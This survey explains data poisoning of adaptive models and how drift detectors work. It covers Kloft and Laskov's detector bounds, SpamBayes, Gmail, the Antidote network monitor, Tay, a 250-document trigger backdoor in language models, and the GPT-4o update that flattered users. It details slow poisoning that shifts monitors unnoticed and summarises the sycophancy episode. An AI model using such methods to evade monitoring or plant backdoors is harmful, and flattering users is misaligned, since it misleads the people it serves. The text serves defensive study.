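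Another option is to drop the old point nearest to the new one, which keeps the remaining points varied. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, an attacker could still move the centre at a steady rate, and when the records had many dimensions, it moved faster than under exponential forgetting.

### How honest traffic limits the shift

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice, honest records continue to arrive and pull the centre back. Suppose that a share *v* of new points is planted, that honest points have their average at the original centre, and that the detector accepts all of them. If the centre has moved by *D* radii, planted points can be at most *D* + 1 radii from the original centre. The centre stops moving when the average of the new points equals its own position:

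*v* × (*D* + 1) = *D*, so *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*)

The shift therefore settles near *r* × *v*/(1 − *v*), where *v*/(1 − *v*) is the number of planted points per honest one. If 5% of the points are planted, the shift settles at about 0.05*r*. An average shift of 3*r* would require at least three planted points for every honest one, or 75% of the traffic, however long the attack lasts.

As in the earlier example of a plain average, a longer memory delays the full effect but does not lower this limit. If 5% of new points are planted and the memory is 1,000, the centre covers half the distance after about 730 new points, of which about 36 are planted. With a memory of 100,000, this takes about 73,000 new points.

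The limit applies to the average position of the centre, which also moves at random. By Kloft and Laskov's bound, for a share of 5% and a memory of 1,000, the long-run standard deviation of this movement is at most about 0.024*r*, almost half the size of the shift. An attacker who needs the detector to fail only once could wait for a favourable moment. A longer memory reduces the random movement.

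### When the detector rejects honest points

Kloft and Laskov call the assumption that the detector accepts all honest points artificial. As the centre moves, the accepted region moves with it, and honest points on the far side can fall outside. At a share of 5%, the shift of 0.053*r* leaves all honest points inside if they are within 0.94*r* of the original centre. If some are close to the edge, the detector begins to reject them.

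When the detector rejects an honest point, that point can't pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises. The honest points it still accepts also lie more toward the attacker's side. Both effects move the centre farther, so the detector may reject more honest points. If all honest points are within *r* of the original centre, the detector rejects them all once the centre has moved more than 2*r*, and the attacker then supplies all the data the detector learns from.

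An operator would see this process as a rise in false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a detector with a cap α on its false-alarm rate, the share of honest points it rejects. If the rate exceeds α, the operator restores a safe version and temporarily stops updating. They prove that the average shift then stays below

*r* × (*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

When α is zero, this is the same as the earlier limit. The table gives the upper limit on the shift, in units of *r*.

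| Attacker's share | No honest points rejected | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 2.5% | Cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.140 | 0.235 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.282 | 0.389 |

With a strict cap, the limit is almost as low as before. A loose cap weakens the limit considerably, especially against an attacker with a small share. The formula probably overstates the shift when the cap is loose, because with a 10% cap it allows a shift of 0.11*r* even without an attacker.

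The proof also assumes that honest traffic does not drift, although drift is the reason for updating the detector. If honest users change their behaviour, many of their records may fall outside the radius. False alarms then exceed the cap, and the detector stops learning when updates are most needed. An attacker who could push the false-alarm rate over the cap would cause the second of Korycki and Krawczyk's harms, obstructing a real adaptation.

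### Tests with real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 requests to a web server at a German research institute, along with 69 attacks of 20 types from a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-character sequences it contained and set the radius so that about 0.1% of legitimate requests would raise a false alarm.

In one experiment, a detector trained on 250 requests dropped the nearest old point at each update, and the attacker supplied all the new data. Depending on the type of attack, the attacker had to replace between 0% and 35% of the original requests (at most about 88) before the detector accepted the attack. The detector's centre moved steadily, at about half the rate given by the formula for exponential forgetting.

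So few planted requests were enough because the attacks were only slightly outside the radius. For a detector trained on 1,000 requests, their typical distance from the edge ranged from 0.058*r* to 0.179*r*. At such distances, a detector that keeps all its data is only slightly harder to poison than one that forgets, for the same *n*. Moving the centre by 0.179*r* takes at least 196 planted points if the detector keeps everything, and at least 179 if it forgets.

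Honest traffic made much more difference. Kloft and Laskov applied a formula to these distances to calculate the smallest share of traffic that an attacker would need. Their text gives a range of 5 to 20%, but the individual values run from 5.5% to 15.2%. They also simulated the attack for which the formula gave 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Such close agreement shows that the formula describes this detector well, but it is weaker evidence about other detectors or sites. The researchers drew requests at random from a small collection, so the honest traffic did not drift during a test. To make up 15% of traffic, an attacker would have to plant about 180 requests for every 1,000 honest ones, which would be hard on a popular site and easy on one with few visitors.

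### From a running average to more complex models

The formulas depend on the detector excluding distant points from its updates. Without this check, the effect of one record is not limited to *r*/*n*. In a plain average of everything that arrives, for example, a single extreme value can move the average as far as many moderate ones. Many classifiers learn from every labelled record they receive, so the formulas do not apply to them directly.

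Neural networks that learn only from data they accept are a closer comparison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested a network that monitors sensor readings in industrial plants. It learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when its reproduction differs too much from the actual reading. They retrained it on new readings that had caused no alarm, some of them planted. On artificial signals, the number of planted sequences needed rose almost in proportion to the size of the false reading that the network would eventually accept, much as in the formula *r* × *i*/*n*. If the false reading was above a certain size, the attack could not succeed without causing an alarm.

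Kravchik and Shabtai then used recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research. None of the ten attacks they tried worked at full size. Smaller versions of four evaded the network, one of them without any poisoning, but adding two related sensors or lowering the alarm threshold stopped these too. The researchers concluded that such detectors are hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reports a less reassuring result with data from the same plant. When the network received only two readings at a time, one of the two poisoning methods succeeded for all seven attacks tested, several of them after a single planted sequence. Longer sequences made poisoning harder. The two studies prepared their attack data differently, which may partly explain the different results. In both, larger false readings generally required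 more planted data, and a lower alarm threshold gave more protection. In Kloft and Laskov's formulas, a smaller *r* also gives more protection but causes more false alarms.

A steady supply of poisoned data also remains a problem for other adaptive models. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse models that learn from one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving too far from their previous parameters. Suppose an attacker poisons a fixed share of the batches, always pushing the data in the same direction. Hu and Duan prove that in some cases no penalty can guarantee that the model's excess error falls to zero, even if the honest data never change. This is because a consistent push can be statistically indistinguishable from a real change.

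If the attacker poisons only a limited number of batches, a check that compares consecutive updates can restore the guarantee. The error can also fall to zero if poisoning is frequent but limited in size and has no consistent direction. These results are consistent with the running average, which stays off-centre as long as planted points keep arriving. However, an error that never reaches zero can still be small, as the shift of 0.05*r* shows.

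Hidden triggers are an exception to the rule that a tiny share of the data can do only tiny damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes on text containing documents planted to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. They trained the models from scratch on fixed collections of text and did not update them in use. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

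Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text. Another likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so nearly all the documents that do contain it are the attacker's. Training on clean text moves the model back toward normal behaviour in general but gives it little evidence about what should follow that phrase.

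The effect of a trigger also has no fixed end, whereas a planted record in a sliding window loses its direct influence on the day it drops out. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned language model for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text alone, the trigger weakened only slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the earlier training data, but they found no clear rule for predicting it.

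## Poisoning of spam filters, network monitors and chatbots

Researchers have poisoned spam filters and network monitors in the laboratory, where they know how much of the data is false. Outsiders have also tried to mislead systems in use, including Gmail and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. These attempts are harder to assess because the main accounts come from the companies, which rarely report how much of the data was malicious or how much damage it did.

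### How SpamBayes learns

SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, learns from messages labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). That year, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how badly an attacker could mislead it by planting messages.

For each word, the filter compares how often the word occurs in the two kinds of mail:

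score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of ham with the word)

A word score near 1 indicates spam, and one near 0 indicates ham (legitimate email). The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it treats a message as ham up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between.

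Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its members receive. This makes the filter an adaptive model, and anyone can add to its training data by sending an email. The attacker controls the text of the planted messages but not their headers, and the filter always trains on them as spam. This is clean-label poisoning, as in the malware study described earlier, because the messages really are spam.

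A spammer can poison a filter by planting messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to mark legitimate mail as spam. If users lose enough mail this way, they will switch the filter off or search their spam folders, and either way they will see the spammer's advertisements.

The formula shows which words are easiest to corrupt. In this invented example, an organisation has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, then receives 101 planted messages. The scores omit the adjustment for rare words.

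| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common office word | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| A client's surname | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The surname changes much more because only ten legitimate messages offset the 101 planted ones.

SpamBayes weights all its training mail equally, however old it is. If the organisation later has ten times as much honest mail with the same mix of words, the surname's score falls only to 0.50.

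### What 1% of the mail could do

The researchers used a public collection of Enron emails with spam added. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus 101 planted messages (about 1% of the training set), each containing the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet posts. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers measured this after a single round of training and did not follow an inbox through weeks of updates.

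Nelson (2010) repeated the test in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, and the filter misclassified 37% of legitimate mail. The figure was 19% when the attack used only the 25,000 most common newsgroup words, and 18% when it used an English dictionary. The dictionary did less harm than the longer newsgroup list because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails. In a theoretical attack with every possible word, the figure was 96%.

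The 1% share is somewhat misleading because the planted messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% they contained about three times as many.

A limit on message size would help, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages had more than 5,000 words. Nelson objects that an attacker could divide the words among more messages, but that would make the attack more conspicuous. Splitting each 90,000-word message into pieces of 5,000 words would turn 101 messages into 1,818, or about 15% of the training mail. A size limit could also exclude long legitimate messages from training, and these are probably more common than the collection suggests because its creators removed many attachments.

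Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack aimed at one particular message. For example, a company competing for a contract might want a rival's bid to end up in the customer's spam folder. The attacker plants messages containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the rival's name and products. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words and added 300 planted messages to an initial inbox of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The attack worked even better in Nelson's later version, which used only longer target messages.

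These results are old, and they apply most directly to filters that rely on word scores alone. Even in 2008, some filters, such as SpamAssassin, used learned word scores as only one part of a larger system.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests whether a message would harm the spam filter before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter on 20 randomly chosen messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it increases errors too much on average.

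The researchers ran a preliminary test of this on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 planted ones from seven versions of the attack. Every planted message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures separated the two groups perfectly.

The gap between ordinary spam and planted messages is smaller than the perfect score suggests. Only about 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Ordinary spam could stop up to 18% of these from being classified correctly, compared with at least 27% for planted messages. Ordinary spam probably did this much damage because the filter was trained on only 20 messages, so each one had a large effect. Nelson's later version sets the threshold by measuring how much messages from the original training set change the filter's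 accuracy. It rejects a new message if its effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the median for those messages.

RONI could not detect the attack on a particular message. That attack is meant to make the filter misclassify an email that has not yet arrived, but the test messages all come from past mail. If none of them mentions the rival company, raising the spam score of its name causes no errors in the test. The defence also requires past mail that is mostly free of planted messages, and it has to train extra models for every new record. This takes little computation for a filter that counts words but would take a lot for a large neural network.

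Their other defence changed the filter's thresholds instead of its training data. The planted words often occur in spam too, so an attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, and a higher threshold might still separate them. With the adjusted thresholds, the filter no longer classified any legitimate message as spam. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when only 1% of the inbox was malicious, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

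Users of SpamBayes noticed the study soon after it appeared. In *interesting paper*, a post to the project's mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) quoted a suggestion that RONI might be worth adding to the software. He replied that he thought he already did something similar by intuition when he trained a filter by hand. The exchange shows some interest in the defence but is not evidence that the project adopted it.

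Nelson also reproduced real emails that resembled the planted ones. The real emails contained many unusual words, and at least one had no advertisement. Their senders may have been trying to poison filters, but this is only a guess from the content. Bulk mailers also add harmless words to get a message past a filter, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Gmail provides much clearer evidence that spammers try to poison filters in use. Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, wrote in the blog post *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

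These spammers supplied false labels, whereas the planted messages in the SpamBayes tests were correctly labelled. If Gmail had learned from the reports without safeguards, it would have let more spam through. Ten years earlier, Nelson and colleagues had suggested that attacks using mail labelled as legitimate could be more powerful than their own attacks.

Bursztein's account shows that spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter, but he doesn't say whether any of the four attempts made it less accurate. He also doesn't say what share of user reports were malicious or how Google noticed them. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so corrupting one classifier might have had little effect on the mail users received.

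Bursztein first advises limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Suppose 1,000 accounts each report 1,000 spam emails as legitimate. A limit of ten reports per account would reduce the total from a million to 10,000, so the spammers would need 100 times as many accounts for the same effect. They might be able to buy them. He notes that other limits on use have created a busy black market in accounts.

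He also warns against giving too much weight to users' corrections. An operator may be tempted to do this because corrections show where the model is wrong. But if 1% of the training records are false corrections and each counts ten times as much as an ordinary record, the false corrections make up about 9% of the total weight.

Bursztein also recommends comparing each new version of a filter with the old one and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages before release. He presents these as general precautions and does not connect any of them to the four attempts.

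The security company Kaspersky writes on its site Securelist that poisoning is far more dangerous than evasion for DeepQuarantine, a model in its spam filter, because the model is one component of a larger system and attackers cannot interact with it directly.

User feedback can also mislead a system without a complex model. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its ranking in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein counts this as poisoning, although the false ratings could have lowered a simple average without corrupting any learned rule.

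### A network monitor retrained every week

Operators of large networks use automatic monitors to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to put it out of service. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied whether an attacker could poison such a monitor beforehand so that it would miss a later flood. This was a laboratory study based on records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes.

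The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across all the network's links, such as a daily rise and fall on many links at once. In Abilene, four patterns were enough. The monitor treats variation that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when the remaining part of a reading is too large. It retrains every week on the previous week's readings, leaving out any that caused an alarm.

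For a week, the attacker sends extra traffic along the route they plan to flood. This makes the traffic on that route vary more, and PCA may then treat the variation as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues measured the share of simulated floods that the monitor missed the following week, averaged over all 144 routes and every five-minute interval.

| Attacker's knowledge | Average extra traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
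|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0 | 3.67% |
| Current traffic on one incoming link | 10% | 28% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 30% | about 90% |

The researchers consider the attacker in the last two rows unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method. They think an operator would probably notice 30% extra traffic. The baseline favours the monitor, because they chose two weeks in which it had missed unusually few floods. Nelson found that even without poisoning, the monitor was poor at detecting floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, since variation on that connection already fitted the patterns it classified as normal.

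The 28% miss rate applies to a single five-minute interval. The researchers point out that an attacker could try repeatedly until one flood got through. A longer flood would have to escape detection in every interval. If the intervals were independent, a 15-minute flood would have only a 2% chance of going undetected. The true chance is probably higher, because a monitor that has learned to accept large swings on a route may miss the flood several intervals in a row.

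### Slow poisoning

An attacker can also increase the extra traffic gradually over several weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog method, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the monitor missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

The gradual increase works because each week's model learns only from readings that the previous week's model accepted. A small change passes as normal and becomes part of the new model, which then accepts a slightly larger change. At the slower growth rates, the monitor rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. At a growth rate of 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month its rejection rate fell to the same level. The accepted region of Kloft and Laskov's detector moves for a similar reason.

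Slow poisoning saves little traffic compared with a single-week attack. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, while the single-week attack needed roughly 18% extra traffic to reach the same miss rate. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the slow attack used simulated traffic. The main advantage of slow poisoning is that traffic does not jump sharply in any single week.

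The researchers had to simulate the traffic because the real records changed too much over six months for the PCA monitor to work reliably from one week to the next. Their simulated weeks contained no lasting drift. They argue this should have made the monitor's task easier, since real drift is hard to tell from poisoning.

The monitor learns only from the previous week, so one week of clean readings after the extra traffic stops should remove most of the effect.

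### A monitor based on medians

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a replacement, Antidote, which still retrains every week but is less sensitive to extreme readings. PCA finds patterns with high variance, and variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few very large values can dominate it. Antidote instead measures variation by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median.

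Five traffic readings of 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 have a standard deviation of 2.8 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 2. If an attacker's extra traffic raises the last reading to 204, the standard deviation rises to 42, but the MAD stays at 2. Large false values can push the MAD up without limit only if they make up at least half of the readings. Antidote also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

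On clean data, Antidote detected floods about as well as the original monitor. Nelson found that 10% extra traffic made the original much worse at separating floods from normal traffic but affected Antidote only slightly. With 20%, the original was close to random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues also report that Antidote rejected more of the poisoned data and protected nearly all routes.

If traffic on a route really becomes more variable for two days a week, a monitor based on medians may continue to treat those readings as abnormal because they are a minority. An attacker who can supply more than half of the readings can still move the median. Later researchers tried gradual poisoning on neural networks, including the industrial monitors described in the previous section, with mixed results.

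### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within a day it had posted racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability, and acknowledged that it had overlooked this kind of abuse while preparing Tay.

Tay may be only partly an example of poisoning, though people often cite it as one. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would become smarter as people chatted with it, which suggests that it learned from users in some way. However, users could also tell Tay to repeat a phrase, and some of its most notorious posts were direct repetitions, which a model can produce without learning anything from users.

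Some of Tay's other offensive replies did not follow a command to repeat. They could have come from recent conversations, from text that Microsoft had used before the release, or from the wording of the user's question. Microsoft never published enough about the system to show which, or said what share of the messages was malicious.

The clearest sign that users had poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have been if it had repeated one group's offensive claim to unrelated people, then stopped when Microsoft restored an earlier copy of the model. If Tay only repeated what the same user had just written, restoring the copy would have made no difference, and the right repair would have been to remove the repeat function. Other people noticed the problem immediately because the posts were public. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot and deleted the worst posts.

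### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

A chatbot can also learn bad behavior from honest users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

GPT-4o did not change its parameters during conversations, but OpenAI periodically trained and released new versions, so it was an adaptive model with long intervals between updates. OpenAI said it had used several reward signals, which are numerical scores for the quality of a reply, in training. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had previously limited flattery.

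This can happen even when no rating is false, as an invented example shows. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses only the main signal, it favours the honest reply. If it adds 0.6 times the user rating to the main signal, the honest reply totals 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14, so training favours the flattering reply.

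No attacker was involved, so removing suspicious accounts would not have helped. Comparing the new version with the old one did not prevent the release either. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but a trial that relies on users' preferences can miss a fault that users enjoy, at least at first. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead.

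### Poisoned documents and images

Language models also learn from public documents, which anyone can write. The experiment by Souly and colleagues with 250 planted documents, described in the previous section, was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025. It was a laboratory test on frozen models, but the researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training companies use to adapt an existing model. The result is therefore relevant to models that receive regular updates.

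The limits on contributions that Bursztein recommends may not stop attacks that need few documents. A cap of 1% of the training data per contributor might restrain spammers who need millions of false reports, but it would not stop an attacker who needs only 250 documents, which make up far less than 1% of the text. A limit on the number of documents per contributor would be stricter, though an attacker could publish under several names.

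The study does not show that anyone has planted such a trigger in a commercial chatbot. Its trigger only made a model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making it give convincing false advice or ignore its safety training. An attacker would also need to get the planted documents through a company's selection process for training data.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) looks for attacks that leave no trace in simple statistics. Its attack changes how often two features appear together in a model's training images without changing how common each feature is.

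| | Original images | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and hat | 250 | 350 |
| Glasses only | 250 | 150 |
| Hat only | 250 | 150 |
| Neither | 250 | 350 |

The original and poisoned collections each contain 500 people with glasses and 500 with hats, so counting each feature separately doesn't reveal the change. But 70% of the people with glasses wear a hat in the poisoned collection, compared with 50% in the original. A model trained on the poisoned images would tend to reproduce this correlation.

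Mohus and colleagues tested the method on two image generators trained on pictures of faces and food. The generators learned the false associations, and their image quality stayed about the same. As in the language-model experiment, the researchers trained each model on a prepared collection instead of updating it in use. The attacker also needs more access than a spammer has, because the method requires knowledge of the dataset and changes existing images. They suggest that language models may be vulnerable too, but they tested only image generators.

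An operator with a clean collection for comparison could detect this kind of poisoning by checking pairs of features. The work grows quickly with the number of features, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Even with no poisoning, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 5,000 of them. The operator also has to know which features to count, and an attacker can choose one that nobody has labelled.

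## How drift detectors work and which changes they miss

A drift detector monitors a stream of data, or a model's errors on it, and signals when something appears to have changed. The operator can then investigate, retrain the model or restore an older version. Detectors that monitor errors measure what the operator cares about most, but they can't work until labels arrive. Monitoring the inputs or the model's scores avoids this delay, but many of the changes found this way are harmless, and some harmful ones are missed.

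### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It counts each prediction as right or wrong and keeps a running error rate *p* over the *i* cases so far. The standard deviation of this rate is

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*)

As long as the data do not change, *p* should fall or level off, and *s* should shrink as cases accumulate. The detector stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest, as *p*_min and *s*_min. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*_min + 2*s*_min and an alarm at *p*_min + 3*s*_min.

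Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong. Then *s* is 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.1190 and the alarm level is 0.1285. Now suppose the error rate jumps to 30%. In the table, exactly 30% of the new cases go wrong, but in practice chance would make the signals come earlier or later.

| New cases | Running error rate *p* | *p* + *s* | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.1095 | None |
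| 50 | 0.110 | 0.1192 | Warning |
| 104 | 0.119 | 0.1286 | Alarm |

If the model handles 20 cases a day, 104 cases take just over five days. If each label arrives 30 days after the prediction, the alarm comes about 35 days after the change. By then the model has handled 700 cases and made 210 errors instead of 70. A faster detector could save at most five of the 35 days.

If an alarm follows the warning, the system trains a new model only on the cases since the warning. If the error rate instead falls before reaching the alarm level, the system treats the warning as false and keeps the old model. In the example, the new model would have only about 55 cases to learn from, which is too few for many kinds of model.

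Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams in which the correct rule changed every 1,000 cases. With DDM, a neural network's final error rate fell on all eight, in one case from 48.9% to 1.9%. A simpler model, the perceptron, improved much less and did slightly worse with DDM on three streams. In six of the eight streams, each change reversed all the labels, which is much easier to detect than most real drift.

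They also used records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, from 1996 to 1998. The task was to predict every half hour whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The table shows the published error rates converted into numbers of wrong predictions.

| Training data | Errors in the last day (48 predictions) | Errors in the last week (336 predictions) |
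|---|---|---|
| All earlier records | 9 | 79 |
| The last year | 6 | 83 |
| Records chosen by DDM | 5 | 67 |
| Best period, chosen with hindsight | 5 | 64 |

For the last day, DDM's advantage over using a year of data was a single prediction. The week's result is more convincing, but it covers only one week. Nobody knows when the market really changed, so the test shows that DDM chose useful training data but not whether its alarms were correct. DDM gave no false alarms on census data collected at a single point in time.

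### Changes that DDM detects late or never

DDM reacts more slowly to a large change as its history grows, because old cases dilute the new errors. If the model in the example had handled 10,000 cases before the jump, the alarm would take about 310 new cases instead of 104. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) also notes that DDM can become insensitive over long periods. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of error-based detectors, a variant called the Reactive Drift Detection Method addresses this problem by discarding outdated records.

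A short history makes small changes hard to detect. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12% after 1,000 cases, and errors then occur at exactly the expected rate, *p* + *s* never exceeds about 0.121. This is high enough for DDM to give a warning after about 1,900 new cases, but too low for an alarm. If the same rise comes after 10,000 cases at 10%, the alarm level is lower, and DDM gives an alarm after about 4,800 new cases.

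Another variant, the Early Drift Detection Method, measures the number of cases between consecutive errors. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), its designers intended it for slow, gradual drift, which DDM had failed to detect. Korycki and Krawczyk write that the method is less sensitive to sudden drift.

The overall error rate can also hide a serious failure when one outcome is rare. Suppose 0.3% of purchases are fraudulent, and a model misses a third of them and wrongly flags 0.9% of all purchases. Its total error rate is 1.0%. If thieves all switch to a method that the model misses completely, every fraud gets through, but the error rate rises only to 1.2%.

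*Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) uses a better measure for such cases. This measure averages the share of harmful programs that the model detects and the share of harmless programs that it recognises as harmless. In the fraud example, the average would fall from 83% to 50%.

### The Page–Hinkley test

The malware study monitors its average with the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations until they amount to a clear change. *NOMAD* (2025) describes the steps. To monitor a model's errors, let *x* be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For each case, the test subtracts the average of *x* so far and a tolerance δ, then adds the result to a running sum *m*:

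*m* = Σ (*x* − average so far − δ)

The test also records the lowest value that *m* has reached, *M*. It gives an alarm when *m* − *M* exceeds a threshold λ.

While the error rate stays at 10%, *m* falls by δ per case on average, so it stays near its lowest value. If the error rate jumps to 30%, *m* starts to rise. With δ = 0.05, λ = 10 and the same 1,000 earlier cases, the alarm comes after about 70 new cases. Doubling λ to 20 reduces false alarms but delays this alarm to about 150 new cases. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, a rise from 10% to 14% never causes an alarm, because the increase of 0.04 is smaller than δ.

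*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists other limits. The test detects changes in an average, so it may miss a change that only makes values more variable. Its basic form also detects only increases, so the operator has to run a second test for decreases. An operator who forecasts electricity demand could detect a change in variability by monitoring squared errors, which grow when forecasts miss by more in either direction.

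The test comes from quality control, where E. S. Page proposed the underlying method in 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) criticises drift researchers for saying almost nothing about how much the monitored values normally vary. The right settings depend on that variation, because a threshold that suits steady readings will cause constant false alarms on erratic ones.

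Successive readings may also be similar, so one high value tends to be followed by several more. The running sum can then reach the threshold without any lasting change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of a system that predicts extreme interference, found that the test gave about ten times too many alarms for this reason. The researchers solved the problem by averaging the readings in blocks of 100 and adjusting the settings on 20 recordings without drift.

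On one kind of drift, the corrected test took an average of 572 readings to raise an alarm, while the study's own detector took 462. When the system used the alarm to decide which data to keep, the slower test made predictions slightly worse. In a version that kept older data and regrouped them, the choice of detector made no measurable difference. The researchers concluded that their gains came mainly from how the system adapted after an alarm.

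### Adaptive windowing

Both detectors so far need a stable earlier period for comparison. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which finds that period itself. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, which can be errors or any other numbers within a known range. After each new value, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points and compares the averages of the two parts. If the difference at any of these points is too large to be due to chance, ADWIN gives an alarm and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

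For values between 0 and 1, the two averages have to differ by more than

ε = √((1/(2*m*)) × ln(4*n*/δ))

Here *n* is the number of values in the window, δ controls how often false alarms occur, and *m* = 1/(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁), where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts. *m* depends mostly on the smaller part, so ten new values cannot cause an alarm unless they differ enormously from the old ones.

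In the example of 1,000 cases at 10% error followed by cases at 30%, the error rates differ by 0.2. With δ = 0.2, the threshold ε falls below this difference after 144 new cases, and ADWIN then discards the 1,000 old cases. The survey by Gama and colleagues defines *m* to be twice as large, so the alarm would come after 67 new cases.

Page–Hinkley was fastest among the main versions of the example because of the values chosen for δ and λ, so these numbers do not rank the detectors. ADWIN's main advantage is that the operator does not have to guess how quickly the world will change. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. Mazzetto and Upfal's later algorithm, which doubles its window as long as the data seem consistent, uses a similar idea.

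A falling error rate can hide drift, as in the loan data mentioned earlier. Gama and colleagues describe a detector that addresses this with two models. One learns from a long history and makes the predictions, while the other learns only from a short recent window. When the second model becomes clearly more accurate, the old data are probably making the first model's predictions worse, so the system replaces it.

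### Detectors that need no labels

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new records on one input at a time. For each possible value, it calculates the share of old records and the share of new records at or below that value. Its result, *D*, is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of last month's purchases cost $50 or less but only 50% of today's do, *D* is at least 0.10.

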